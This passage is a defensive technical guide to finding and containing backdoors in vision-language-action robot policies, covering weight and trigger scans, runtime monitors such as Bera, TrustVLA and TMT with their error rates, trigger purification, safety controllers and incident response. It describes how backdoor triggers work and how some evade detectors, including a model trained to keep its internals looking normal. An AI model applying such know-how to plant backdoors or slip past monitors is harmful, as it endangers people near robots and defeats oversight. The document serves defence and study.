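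*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scanner for backdoors in text encoders, the part of a model that processes words. The team noticed that a trigger word makes the representations of all the words in a sentence unusually similar, so their scanner searches for an artificial word embedding that has this effect. On 3,600 models it achieved an F1 score of 89.9%, a measure that combines the share of backdoors found with the share of alarms that are correct. Each scan took about five minutes on a consumer graphics card. The scanner also found backdoor-like features in OpenAI's official CLIP model, which nobody had tampered with, so the team added a step to filter these out.

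Scores like this can mislead a builder, because backdoored models are probably rare outside the lab. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models but flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would raise about 101 alarms, and about 100 of them would be false.

### Scanning weights and internal activity

Weight scanning checks a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes a scanner that computes 62 indicators from a model's final layer. It detected backdoors with over 97% accuracy and took about a millisecond per model, which would be fast enough for a hub to scan every upload. However, checking only the final layer is poorly suited to robot policies, because attacks such as INFUSE do not modify the action head, which contains that layer.

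Large models are also harder to check. In TrojAI, weight analysis worked best on small models when the teams had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. It was much less effective on large models, where a backdoor's traces are hard to find among billions of ordinary weights.

AI agents may do better. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an agent read-only access to a model's weights and asked whether anyone had edited them. The agent could not run the model or see a clean copy. It flagged all seven backdoored vision-language models and none of the clean ones. One of the seven was PaliGemma, which π0 and π0.5 are built on. The signs of editing included a few layers whose weights were unusually large compared with those of neighbouring layers, and weights that pointed towards a particular output word, such as "Safe".

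This is the most promising result for a builder who has no original to compare with, but in such a small sample, seven detections out of seven are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65%. AI agents made all seven backdoors by editing weights directly. Ordinary training spreads its changes over many more weights, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could find a backdoor made that way.

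A defender can also examine a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained a tool to break the activity of two language models into separate features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and a feature that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the resulting behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises other experiments in which simple classifiers detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave, without needing examples of its trigger. These classifiers still rely on activity that occurs only when the trigger is present, so in acceptance testing they can make tests that deliberately vary the inputs more sensitive, but can't replace them.

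### Why these methods don't transfer easily to robots

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run a trigger search or a weight scan on a VLA model before deployment and reported how often the result was correct. In one of the closest experiments, Fu and colleagues reset modules to try to repair a model without first determining whether it had a backdoor. In another, *TMT* adapted detectors for image and language models to robot policies, but used them as monitors during operation, and they did poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

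Trigger inversion for classifiers runs a separate search for each possible wrong answer, which is practical only when there are few of them. This isn't feasible for OpenVLA, because one action consists of seven numbers with 256 possible values each, which gives about 72 quadrillion combinations, and a rollout can contain hundreds of actions.

The action an attacker wants can also change from moment to moment. Opening the gripper is correct above the plate but wrong on the way there, so a search can't simply treat "gripper opens" as the forbidden output. A task can fail in many ways, and the failure may become clear only after the arm has interacted with real objects. An optimiser can calculate how a pixel affects the next action but can't easily trace that effect through a collision or a dropped cup.

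Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *When Attention Betrays* that triggers combining an image and a phrase often evade trigger inversion and other defences that examine only one kind of input.

One possible adaptation is to drop the target action and search for any small change to the image that greatly alters the downloaded model's predicted movement. Printed patterns can also confuse clean models, so running the same search on a trusted model would give a baseline for comparison. The search might find a backdoor that acts immediately, but it would probably miss one that makes the robot drift slowly. Until someone measures the method's error rates on robot policies, a builder can't conclude that a model is safe because the search found nothing.

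### Pass, fail and inconclusive

The builder should write down the criteria before testing, including what counts as a dangerous event. Missing a cup is an ordinary failure, but dangerous events could include opening the gripper while carrying something, leaving the work area or fetching an object nobody asked for.

| Test | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and settings | Unexplained difference in a supposedly exact copy | No original; legitimate fine-tuning | Every tensor and setting matches |
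| Actions on recorded observations | Large difference that the builder traces to altered files | Large difference without a known cause; no trusted model | Differences within a limit set beforehand |
| Deliberate variation | One change repeatedly causes a dangerous event in the download but not in the trusted model | Policy too unreliable to judge; suspicious result not yet repeated | No such effect in any planned combination |
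| Blind rollouts | A dangerous event that the builder can reproduce | A dangerous event that they can't reproduce; too few rollouts | No dangerous event in the planned number |
| Trigger search or weight scan | An alarm that leads to a working trigger | Any other result | Not yet possible for VLA models |

A single fail result is enough to reject the model. It doesn't prove sabotage, because a policy nobody tampered with can learn a dangerous shortcut by accident, but the robot is unsafe either way. An inconclusive result calls for more testing or a better-documented model. Many policies will get inconclusive results, because when a policy fails half its ordinary tasks, failures caused by a backdoor are hard to distinguish from the rest.

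Builders who fine-tune a downloaded model should check its weights and settings before training, then run the behavioural tests on the fine-tuned policy that will control the robot.

If the builder planned 299 rollouts and saw no dangerous event, they can say with 95% confidence that such events occur in fewer than 1% of rollouts, but only for the conditions tested. To make the same claim while allowing for one event, they need to plan 473 rollouts from the start. Adding rollouts after a bad result until the average looks acceptable would make the confidence figure meaningless.

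The builder can also list the objects, wordings and poses that had no visible effect. They can't claim that the model has no backdoor, because a trigger could be outside that list. The figures stop applying if the robot moves to a workplace with different objects, or if someone changes the checkpoint, the action statistics or the software that runs them.

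## Detecting a trigger while the robot is running

Tests before deployment can miss a backdoor because the builder has to guess the trigger. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the policy while the robot works, so the builder doesn't have to guess. Any trigger must appear in the camera image, the instruction or the joint readings when it takes effect, and the policy's internal activity will probably change. The monitor then has a fraction of a second to distinguish that change from the ordinary effect of a new object or task.

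Three defences published in 2026 try to detect triggers while a VLA model is running: Bera in February, TrustVLA in July and TMT in October. All three examine the values the network computes as it runs and leave its weights unchanged. Bera and TrustVLA also try to remove the trigger from the input image so that the robot can finish its task, while TMT only raises an alarm.

### Bera: rebuilding part of the picture

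Li and colleagues based Bera, which they present in *When Attention Betrays*, on a pattern in how backdoored models use attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of the input more weight than others. In the early layers, attention looked much the same whether or not the trigger was in view. In the deeper layers it moved away from the object the robot was supposed to grasp and onto the trigger. Bera works as follows:

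1. **Building a reference.** The builder runs the robot on ordinary tasks and takes about a fifth of the successful attempts. From these, Bera calculates the average *μ* of the vision encoder's patch representations and their covariance Σ, which describes how they normally vary.
2. **Measuring distance.** For each patch *b* in a new image, it calculates *s* = (*b* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*b* − *μ*) and flags the patch if *s* is above a threshold.
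3. **Checking attention.** In each layer from the middle of the network onwards, it sorts the patches into six groups by how much attention they receive and keeps the group that receives the most. It treats a patch as part of a trigger only if the distance test flagged it too.
4. **Rebuilding the image.** It masks those patches, and a separate network fills them in from the rest of the scene. The policy then chooses its action from the rebuilt picture.

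The covariance makes the distance depend on how much clean patches vary. If each patch is described by a single number, and clean patches average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, a patch at 8 has a distance of 9. With a standard deviation of 3, the same patch has a distance of only 1. The choice of six groups is harder to justify, because Li and colleagues picked it to match the six joints of the arm, which have no obvious connection with how attention is spread over an image.

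Bera was tested on real robots running OpenVLA and another policy, DexGraspVLA. The four tasks were grasping a drink can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands, and the trigger was a checkerboard covering a tenth of the view. Without a defence, the trigger produced the attacker's unsafe movement, such as hitting a teddy bear or the table, in 90% to 97% of attempts. With Bera, it did so in 3% to 13%. When the trigger was absent, Bera lowered task success by at most one attempt in 30.

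Preventing the unsafe movement is easier than getting the robot to complete its original task. With the defence on DexGraspVLA, the robot completed that task in 74% of triggered attempts, compared with 88% when there was no trigger and no defence. With the best of the six rival methods, the figure was 34%. Blanking out the suspicious patches instead of rebuilding the picture lowered a score combining ordinary success and resistance to the attack from 87.5 to 68.3.

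Each figure comes from 30 attempts, so the 6.67% that Bera achieved on some tasks corresponds to two attempts, and the true rate could be as high as 22%. The recordings also paired a single image, taken before the arm moved, with the whole movement that followed, so they provide little evidence about a trigger that comes into view halfway through a task. Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which looked natural in the scene. This is a serious weakness because an attacker who wants an inconspicuous trigger would choose something like a bottle cap over a checkerboard.

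### TrustVLA: finding the region that causes the alarm

TrustVLA comes from Fu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Bera's. It measures how uncertain the model seems about each patch at each layer. A language model normally converts its internal numbers into scores for possible output tokens only at the last layer. TrustVLA applies that final step at every layer and treats each token's score as evidence *e*. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary, the uncertainty for one patch is

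*u* = *V* / (*E* + 2*V*)

where *E* is the sum of the evidence for all tokens. With no evidence *u* is 0.5, and it approaches zero as evidence accumulates. Fu and colleagues use *u* as a warning sign and don't claim that it is a true probability.

In an ordinary scene, *u* differs from patch to patch, but in the backdoored models examined, a trigger made it nearly uniform. As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose one patch has evidence *V* and another has 3*V*, which gives uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If the trigger multiplies the evidence everywhere by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

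The monitor combines three measurements into one score:

*R* = *r*_collapse + *r*_evidence + *r*_early

The first term rises when uncertainty is unusually low, the second when evidence builds up unusually fast, and the third when patches differ unusually in the earliest layer. The builder records *R* during clean rollouts and sets the alarm threshold just above nearly all of those values.

After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for the cause. It lists patches that receive much more attention in the deep layers than in the network as a whole, groups them into small regions of at most 16 of the 256 patches, and temporarily masks each region. The useful quantity is the drop in the score:

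Δ = *R*(original image) − *R*(masked image)

It accepts a region only if masking it brings *R* back below the threshold, and it prefers small regions that lower *R* by a large amount. It then fills in the region from the surrounding image. If no region qualifies, the system should stop the robot safely.

The masking test works better than looking at attention alone, because a clean model also attends to the cup it is about to grasp. In a separate test, repairs based only on attention restored success in 74% of triggered rollouts, compared with 88% for the full method.

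Fu and colleagues repeated their 500-rollout tests of OpenVLA with TrustVLA running. The attack success rate, which they define as the share of ordinary success that the trigger still destroys, fell from 100% to an average of 7.0% for BadVLA and from 100% to 2.2% for INFUSE, the backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning. The defense was weakest against BadVLA on the long tasks of LIBERO-10, where the robot succeeded in 92.8% of rollouts without the trigger and 84.0% with it. The monitor caught the trigger in all 500 of those rollouts, so the remaining failures came from the repair. When the team gave the system the trigger's exact location, success rose to 91.6%.

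TrustVLA raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack, which puts the true rate below about 0.15% in those conditions. It missed 11 of 2,000 BadVLA rollouts and none of the INFUSE ones. False alarms become more common when the threshold is set from too little clean data. In a smaller test on saved internal measurements, 17.2% of clean samples raised an alarm with a threshold set from five samples, compared with 2.5% with a threshold set from 40. These percentages are not comparable with the rollout figures, but they suggest that a builder should record dozens of clean runs.

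TrustVLA worked less well on π0.5, which has a flow-matching head. It cut BadVLA's attack success rate from nearly 100% to between 0.4% and 24.1%, depending on the task group. In tests on a real robot arm, with a purple block as the trigger, TrustVLA raised task success from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 with strawberries and 24 in 30 with blocks. Both results were slightly below the same policy's success rate without the trigger.

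The policy itself took roughly 100 milliseconds per query. Monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds in clean rollouts and an average of 16 to 50 in triggered ones. That average understates the longer pauses, because the search for a region ran in only 3% to 8% of queries. Dividing the extra time by that share suggests that each search took about 0.4 seconds, long enough for an arm to finish a short movement unless something holds it still.

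Fu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own monitor, TrustVLA, by training a BadVLA model to keep its internal measurements normal when it saw the trigger. TrustVLA still caught all 50 triggered rollouts in each of two versions. This is encouraging, but the test covered one attack on one group of tasks, and an outside attacker would have more time and a stronger reason to succeed.

### TMT: learning what normal processing looks like

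*TMT* addresses the harder problem of detecting a trigger that appears during a task the monitor has never seen. It trains two small networks on clean rollouts of the suspect policy and calculates two scores.

The first score concerns the token sequence *X* that enters the language-model backbone, meaning the image patches and the words of the instruction. During training, TMT mixes *X* with random noise *ε* in a proportion *t* and trains a network *f* to predict *ε* − *X* from the mixture:

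*Z* = (1 − *t*)*X* + *tε*

The network also receives *c*, the average of the tokens from the previous query, so that it knows what the robot was just looking at. When the robot is running there is no added noise, so *t* is 0. Since the noise averages to zero, the best prediction is then simply −*X*. The score measures how far the network is from that answer:

*s* = ‖*X* + *f*(*X*, 0; *c*)‖² / (*Nd*)

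*N* is the number of tokens and *d* is the length of each one. The two terms nearly cancel on familiar scenes, but the prediction is worse on unfamiliar ones, so the score rises.

The other score follows the tokens through the backbone. If *H*ᵢ is their representation at layer *i*, the change from one layer to the next is

Δᵢ = (*H*ᵢ₊₁ − *H*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ

where *σ*ᵢ adjusts for the fact that some layers make larger changes than others. A second network predicts Δᵢ from *H*ᵢ. TMT averages the errors for the worst-predicted tokens, so a small trigger doesn't get lost among hundreds of ordinary patches. It raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

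In the main experiment, the researchers trained TMT on clean rollouts of three LIBERO-10 tasks, then tested it on backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT performing other LIBERO-10 tasks. TMT detected 100% of the rollouts with BadVLA's trigger, 83.43% with GoBA's and 73.6% with DropVLA's. It raised at least one false alarm in 0.57%, 8.57% and 0% of clean rollouts, respectively.

These results are less impressive given a condition in the paper's appendix: TMT monitors only one pair of adjacent layers, chosen after it has already flagged a suspicious rollout on a familiar task. The figures for new tasks therefore apply only to a monitor that has already been exposed to the trigger. Until then, a builder would have only the token score, which on new tasks caught every BadVLA rollout but just 15.2% of DropVLA's and 0.57% of GoBA's. On familiar tasks, the token score alone caught at least 95% for all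 three attacks. Recording clean rollouts of every task the robot will perform is therefore far better than relying on TMT to generalise.

Detection can also come too late. TMT caught GoBA within 0.28 policy queries on average, which leaves time to stop an arm that is still reaching for the wrong object. For DropVLA, the average was 5.68 queries, counting only the rollouts in which TMT detected the attack. If the policy outputs eight actions per query, the arm makes about 45 movements before the alarm. DropVLA opens the gripper almost at once, so the robot would usually have dropped the object by then.

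The researchers also put GoBA into π0.5 on a WidowX arm. In one recording, the instruction was to put a carrot in a pot, but an aubergine on the table made the arm pick up a knife and carry it to the middle of the workspace. TMT detected every triggered rollout on two unfamiliar tasks, with no false alarms. A much simpler detector that used only the robot's joint state did the same, which suggests that this test was easy. The reported rates are consistent with a test of 60 clean rollouts, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 5%.

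### Why TrustVLA failed in TMT's tests

*TMT* also ran TrustVLA on the same rollouts, which provides an outside check on TrustVLA. The table gives the share of triggered rollouts each method detected, followed by the share of clean rollouts it wrongly flagged.

| Attack and tasks | TMT: detected / false alarms | TrustVLA: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA, new tasks | 100% / 0.57% | 100% / 0.57% |
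| GoBA, new tasks | 83.43% / 8.57% | 18.0% / 50.86% |
| DropVLA, new tasks | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| BadVLA, familiar tasks | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.2% |
| GoBA, familiar tasks | 95.4% / 0.6% | 18.6% / 22.2% |
| DropVLA, familiar tasks | 100% / 1.25% | 10.0% / 21.88% |
| GoBA, real arm, new tasks | 100% / 0% | 0% / 8.33% |

For BadVLA the two papers agree. For GoBA, TrustVLA flagged clean rollouts *more* often than triggered ones, so its alarms were worse than useless.

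TrustVLA also did badly on familiar tasks, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason for its poor results. The attacks themselves probably explain more. Fu and colleagues designed their score around BadVLA and INFUSE, whose triggers made uncertainty collapse across the whole image. GoBA instead teaches the policy a second, orderly task, and a policy picking up a labelled box may process the scene much as it would for any other object. DropVLA's trigger in these tests combined a red dot with the word "carefully", and the TrustVLA paper had limited its claims to visual triggers.

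Other explanations are more mundane. Fu and colleagues used OpenVLA, while *TMT* used OpenVLA-OFT, which produces actions differently, so the score may have needed more adjustment than it got. *TMT* describes its comparison as post-hoc, and its researchers had an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's. They also left out INFUSE, so nobody has tested TMT on the backdoor most likely to survive a builder's fine-tuning.

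Older detectors did no better on new tasks. STRIP, designed for image classifiers, alters the input in several ways and checks whether the prediction stays unusually stable. On new tasks, it scored triggered GoBA rollouts higher than clean ones 94% of the time but detected only 4% of them, compared with 80.4% on familiar tasks. The researchers had set the detection threshold on familiar tasks, and it was too high for the new ones. STRIP and TeCo, another classifier method, also need several predictions for every camera image, which made them too slow for the real arm.

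Monitors that look for ordinary robot failures can miss a different kind of attack, in which the robot smoothly completes the wrong task. ReDiffuser, one such monitor, detected only 15.14% of rollouts under GoBA, which can produce this behavior. It detected every rollout under BadVLA, which makes the arm wander off as a failing policy might.

In November 2026, Syeda and Elmahallawy reported new backdoors that some detectors miss and others catch. A monitor that works on published attacks may not work on new ones.

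### Purification, if the trigger is known

Once a builder has identified a trigger, *TMT* describes how to train the policy to ignore it, even without a clean copy of the model. The method, self-distillation, uses the backdoored policy as its own teacher, because the policy still behaves well when the trigger is absent.

The builder makes two copies of the policy and freezes one, the teacher. The teacher sees a scene *o* without the trigger and chooses an action. A simulator carries out the same action in two matching scenes, one without the trigger and one with it, which gives a pair of images *o* and *õ* that differ only in the trigger. The other copy, the student, then learns to produce the teacher's normal action for both:

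*L* = ‖student(*o*) − teacher(*o*)‖² + ‖student(*õ*) − teacher(*o*)‖²

The first term preserves ordinary skill, and the second breaks the link between the trigger and the malicious action. This matched-scene training restored success in triggered rollouts to above 92% and changed success without the trigger by at most 2.2 percentage points.

The second image must contain the trigger, so the builder has to know what the trigger is or at least have footage of it. Matching scenes are easy to produce in a simulator, but on a real arm, someone would have to arrange the table twice for each movement or edit the object into recorded images. TrustVLA's masking search could help by identifying the object that set off an alarm, although nobody has tested the two methods together. Purification is also specific to the trigger used. If the attacker planted one backdoor for a blue mug and another for a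 red stick, training on pictures of the mug gives no assurance that the stick's backdoor is gone.

### What a false-alarm rate means in a working day

A false-rejection rate of 8.57% may sound tolerable. For a robot that makes 500 clean attempts a day, it means

500 × 0.0857 ≈ 43 false alarms a day

If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take more than three and a half hours, and most owners would turn the monitor off within a week. At TMT's 0.6% rate for GoBA on familiar tasks, the same robot would raise three alarms.

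As with scans of downloaded models, most alarms will be false if triggers are rare. If a trigger appears in one of every 1,000 attempts, only about one alarm in 100 is real at a detection rate of 83.43%. Every alarm is false if the model has no backdoor, which is probably true of most downloads.

Whether to act on an alarm then depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of attempts with a trigger, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. If *H* is the harm that a timely stop prevents and *C* the cost of an unnecessary one, stopping is worthwhile when

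*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

With the numbers above, *H* has to be at least 103 times *C*. Preventing a badly placed cup wouldn't justify so many interruptions, but keeping a knife away from someone's hand would. The calculation also assumes that the alarm comes in time, and that often wouldn't be true for DropVLA.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed version of this calculation for monitors that detect ordinary failures. It compares the time lost when a robot stops and restarts with the time saved by ending failing attempts early. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would lose more time than it saved if it interrupted more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. For one monitor tested on OpenVLA-OFT, which checked whether the hand was still moving, the limit was 1.01%, but it interrupted 7.25%. The calculation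 leaves out injuries and damage, so these limits don't apply directly to backdoors, but they show that even a low rate of false alarms can cancel out the time a monitor saves.

Conformal prediction is a common way to set a monitor's alarm thresholds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses it to build a limit for each moment of a task from a set of successful rollouts, so that no more than a chosen share of new successful rollouts should cross the limit. The guarantee holds only if the new rollouts resemble the old ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds on validation data to allow 5% false alarms, but a monitor that read OpenVLA-OFT's internal activity raised false alarms in 26.5% of new successful rollouts. A builder should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again after moving the robot, changing the lighting or adding a task.

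### What the monitors require

All three defences need access to the policy's internal activity. The builder has this access when the checkpoint runs on their own computer, but not when they use a cloud service that returns only actions. The builder also has to modify the code that runs the policy, and the required changes differ between models.

These monitors also need clean calibration data, recorded with the suspect policy. For TMT, a recording is clean if no trigger is present, even if the robot fails at its task. A builder who doesn't know the trigger can't be certain it is absent. If the trigger is a blue mug that sits on the bench throughout the recordings, the monitor may learn to treat the triggered state as normal. It makes sense to clear the workspace before recording and to discard any rollout in which the robot does something strange.

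Bera and TrustVLA work best on a small trigger in one part of the image. They can't paint over a word or a starting pose, and a trigger that changes the colour of the whole picture leaves no small region to repair. For such cases, Fu and colleagues recommend stopping instead of attempting a repair. TMT doesn't need to locate the trigger, but its researchers tested words only together with the red dot. None of the three teams tested a starting-pose trigger.

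Automatic repair can also be dangerous. If the monitor mistakes a person's hand or an unfamiliar tool for a trigger and paints over it, the policy will plan its next movement from an image that omits the hand or tool. Where people work within reach of the arm, a builder should use these methods to raise an alarm without altering the image.

### What the robot should do when an alarm sounds

Freezing the robot after detecting a trigger is usually fine if it is a light arm holding a sponge. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can create a new hazard if the robot is carrying something heavy or keeping its balance. For example, a humanoid that stops mid-step may fall over. Cutting the power can be worse than freezing, because a cheap arm without brakes then drops, along with whatever it is holding.

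Industrial robot makers have long treated stopping as several different functions. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a summary of the standard for industrial robots, lists separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops, and also covers how a robot holds its position. A backdoor alarm should usually lead to a controlled stop. A person should always be able to use the emergency stop, whatever the monitor does.

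For a small arm on a table, a reasonable response is to discard the remaining actions in the current chunk, hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it is. Opening the gripper as a precaution would do what DropVLA's attacker wants. If the arm is holding something, it can then lower the object onto a clear surface, let go and move away. Another survey with the main title *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of putting down a mug, which requires a suitable surface and a clear path to it.

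Ordinary code written in advance has to carry out this routine instead of the suspect policy, because the trigger may still be in view. The routine should also depend on the camera as little as possible, since, according to that survey, one sensor fault can disable both the check on an action and the fallback. The arm's joint readings and a fixed, empty set-down area are more dependable.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of response matters as much as the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored simulated robots to saved moments in failed attempts and tried different continuations. In one set of 66 failures, the policy had a good chance of recovering by itself in 14. When it could also use a short routine that paused, set down any held object and backed away, that number rose to 34. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same policy, the routine reduced the number of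 recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43. A fixed routine can spoil an attempt that was going well, so the builder should test it on each task before relying on it.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that fallbacks such as safe stops, backup controllers and calls for human help each work only under certain conditions. Holding still works only if the motors can bear the load until someone arrives. Calling a person works only if someone is on duty and can reach the robot without walking into its path. A backup controller needs data on where the arm is and what it is carrying.

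The robot shouldn't automatically try again after a failure. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that a failure in simulation might justify an automatic retry, while the same failure on a real robot holding something fragile might need a pause and a person's approval. If a backdoor caused the failure, a retry with the trigger still present will probably end the same way. The person who responds should photograph the scene before clearing it, then check that the load is stable and the area is empty before letting the arm move.

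## Limiting harm and responding to a tampered model

A tampered model may pass every check, and a monitor may miss its trigger. The damage the robot can then do depends on limits that apply whatever the model outputs.

### Limits the model can't change

The policy should only propose movements. A separate safety controller measures the arm's actual position and speed, and slows or stops the arm if either exceeds a fixed limit. The simplest controllers use neither the camera image nor the instruction, so a trigger in either has no effect on them. They also work when the action statistics have been altered, because they measure the arm's actual movement.

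These limits work only if no downloaded file, and no program on the policy's computer, can change them. Industrial arms usually store them in the manufacturer's controller, behind a password. The SO-101 and similar desktop arms have no separate safety controller, and the program that runs the policy can often change the motors' torque settings. Owners of these arms have to rely on weak motors, an empty table and a power switch within reach.

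Engineers keep safety controllers simple so they can estimate how often the controllers will fail. They calculate a controller's failure rate from those of its parts, and a common target is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a neural network meets this target by testing alone, engineers would have to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one robot.

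Fixed limits don't adapt to obstacles that move. *Control barrier functions*, which *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as a fast and minimally invasive way to enforce safety, can do so. Let *h* be the distance from the arm to the nearest obstacle, minus a safety margin. The filter replaces the policy's action *u*ₚ with the closest action *u* that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

If *α* is 2 per second and *h* is 20 cm, the arm may approach the obstacle at up to 40 cm a second. When *h* falls to 2 cm, the limit drops to 4 cm a second, and when *h* is zero, the arm can't get any closer.

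Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, put a filter of this kind around π0.5 without retraining the model. On SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark for collision avoidance, the filter raised the policy's collision avoidance rate from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the policy also completed more tasks. The filter ran in real time on a Franka arm while people interfered. But the simulated robot still collided about 9% of the time, even though nobody had trained the policy to cause harm. The filter also depends on its own sensors to locate obstacles.

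Some filters rely partly on the model they check. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* is guided by the policy's attention, which Li and colleagues found a trigger can redirect when they developed Bera. A builder worried about tampering should prefer a filter whose only input from the model is the proposed action.

### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. A3's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) announced the standard's first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers its installation and use.

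A safety function is a protective function, such as a speed limit, whose failure could increase a risk. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition of Part 1 required a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists other changes, including a mandatory annex on how well these functions must perform and a new clause on cybersecurity. The Robot Report notes that the cybersecurity requirements apply only as far as they concern the safety of industrial robots. For example, an intruder's ability to raise the speed limit would be relevant, but the theft of training recordings probably wouldn't be.

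ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so buying an arm that meets the standard doesn't make the finished installation safe. The company that adds the gripper, policy and task still has to assess the whole installation. Part 1 of the standard excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can access, so it doesn't cover a VLA robot sold for home kitchens.

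### An arm with a knife

Consider an arm that takes a knife from a rack and lays it on a chopping board while a cook works nearby. In this invented example, the safety controller limits the hand to 25 cm a second and stops the arm when the cook comes too close. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person may approach at 1.6 metres a second. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop the arm, the distance at which it must begin to react is

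*S* = (1.6 × 0.4) + (0.25 × 0.1) + 0.04 + 0.10 ≈ 0.8 m

The first term is how far the cook walks, the next two are how far the arm moves before and during braking, and the last is a margin for sensor error. The cook's walking accounts for 64 of the 80 cm, so slowing the arm further would barely shorten the distance.

The controller must measure this distance from the tip of the knife. If it tracks only the gripper, a 20 cm blade reduces the actual distance by a quarter. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter treats a grasped object as an extension of the arm.

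Force limits are a poor defence when a robot is holding a blade. A 50-newton push from a blunt gripper, spread over a square centimetre, may only bruise. The same force applied through a blade edge 1 cm long and 0.01 mm wide produces a thousand times the pressure.

An emergency stop helps only after someone reacts. If that takes one second, the robot's hand has already moved 25 cm. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards, not replace them.

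| What the backdoor makes the arm do | What stops it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Swing the knife fast | Speed limit | The same swing, more slowly |
| Reach towards the cook | Workspace limit; stop at 80 cm | Contact if the sensors don't detect the cook |
| Press the blade against a hand | Nothing reliable, since the force limit is too high for a blade | A deep cut |
| Drop the knife on the way | A lock that lets the gripper open only just above the board | A careless release over the board |
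| Fetch a knife instead of a spoon | A locked knife rack | The same mistake whenever the rack is open |
| Leave the blade sticking out over the edge of the board | None of these limits | The cook brushes against it |
| Put a knife used on raw meat with the clean ones | None of these limits | Contaminated food |

The limits don't block the last two actions because every position, speed and force involved is permitted. The arm moves the right object to the wrong place, much as the GoBA and BackdoorVLA backdoors did with a box and a piece of chicken. SilentDrift's errors of a few centimetres could also stay within the limits.

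Preventing such actions requires a check on the result. The builder could use a holder that accepts a knife only handle-up, or a second camera with separate software that inspects the board before the cook returns. *Your Model Already Knows* cites filters that enforce semantic constraints, which are rules that depend on what an object is. An example would be a rule against carrying a blade above a person's hand. These filters have to recognise the blade and the hand, and the model they use for this may come from the same hub. If the task allows it, a person should handle the knives and the robot should have no access to them.

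### Separating the policy server

A running policy server needs the checkpoint, the robot's observations and a way to return actions. It doesn't need internet access, a hub token or passwords for other machines. A firewall should let only the robot's computer connect to the server and block every connection the server tries to open, except one to a logging machine. The logging machine should accept new entries without letting the server delete old ones. With these limits, an attacker who gets malicious code running on the server, or breaks in through a flaw such as CVE-2026-25874, has little to steal and can reach few other machines.

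The server also shouldn't be able to log in to the safety controller. Otherwise an intruder could raise the speed limit before moving the arm.

The robot needs a safe response to losing its connection to the server. An arm that executes 15 actions a second and has 50 queued would keep moving for more than three seconds after the connection dropped. A timer on the robot's computer can discard the queue and start a controlled stop if the server's regular signal doesn't arrive. The Machinery Regulation requires that network failures don't lead to hazardous situations.

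### What to do after finding a tampered model

These steps apply once a builder has good reason to suspect a model, without waiting for proof.

1. **Stop the fleet.** The builder should stop every robot that runs the checkpoint or a model fine-tuned from it, because another robot may be about to encounter the same trigger. Robots that are carrying something should first put it down using the routine written in advance.
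2. **Preserve the logs and the exact revision.** This includes camera images, instructions, joint readings, actions, safety-controller records, the full commit hash and every file on the robot with its digest. Downloading the model again is no substitute, because the publisher may have changed the repository or the hub may have disabled it.
3. **Find every descendant.** Fine-tuned and compressed copies have different digests, so the builder has to search training records or an AI bill of materials for the original hash. The search should include policies trained on recordings of the suspect robot, which may have learned its behaviour from them.
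4. **Return to a known good version.** The previous version may contain the same backdoor. The builder needs one from before the suspect component entered the system, and should test it with the suspected trigger in an empty workspace. If there is no such version, the robot should stay off.
5. **Tell the hub and the publisher.** A useful report includes the repository, hash, digests and a recording of the behaviour. It should go to a private security contact, since a public post would reveal the trigger to anyone near an affected robot. If someone may have hijacked the publisher's account, the builder should use contact details from the publisher's own website.
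6. **Warn users.** The warning should identify the affected versions and tell owners how to check theirs and what to do immediately. A company that can't stop its customers' robots remotely has to send this warning during the first step.

Deciding whether to name the trigger can be hard. If the trigger is a common object, such as a blue mug, owners need to know because they could set off the backdoor by accident. If it is an invented word that nobody would say by chance, the company can reasonably withhold it until most owners have replaced the model.

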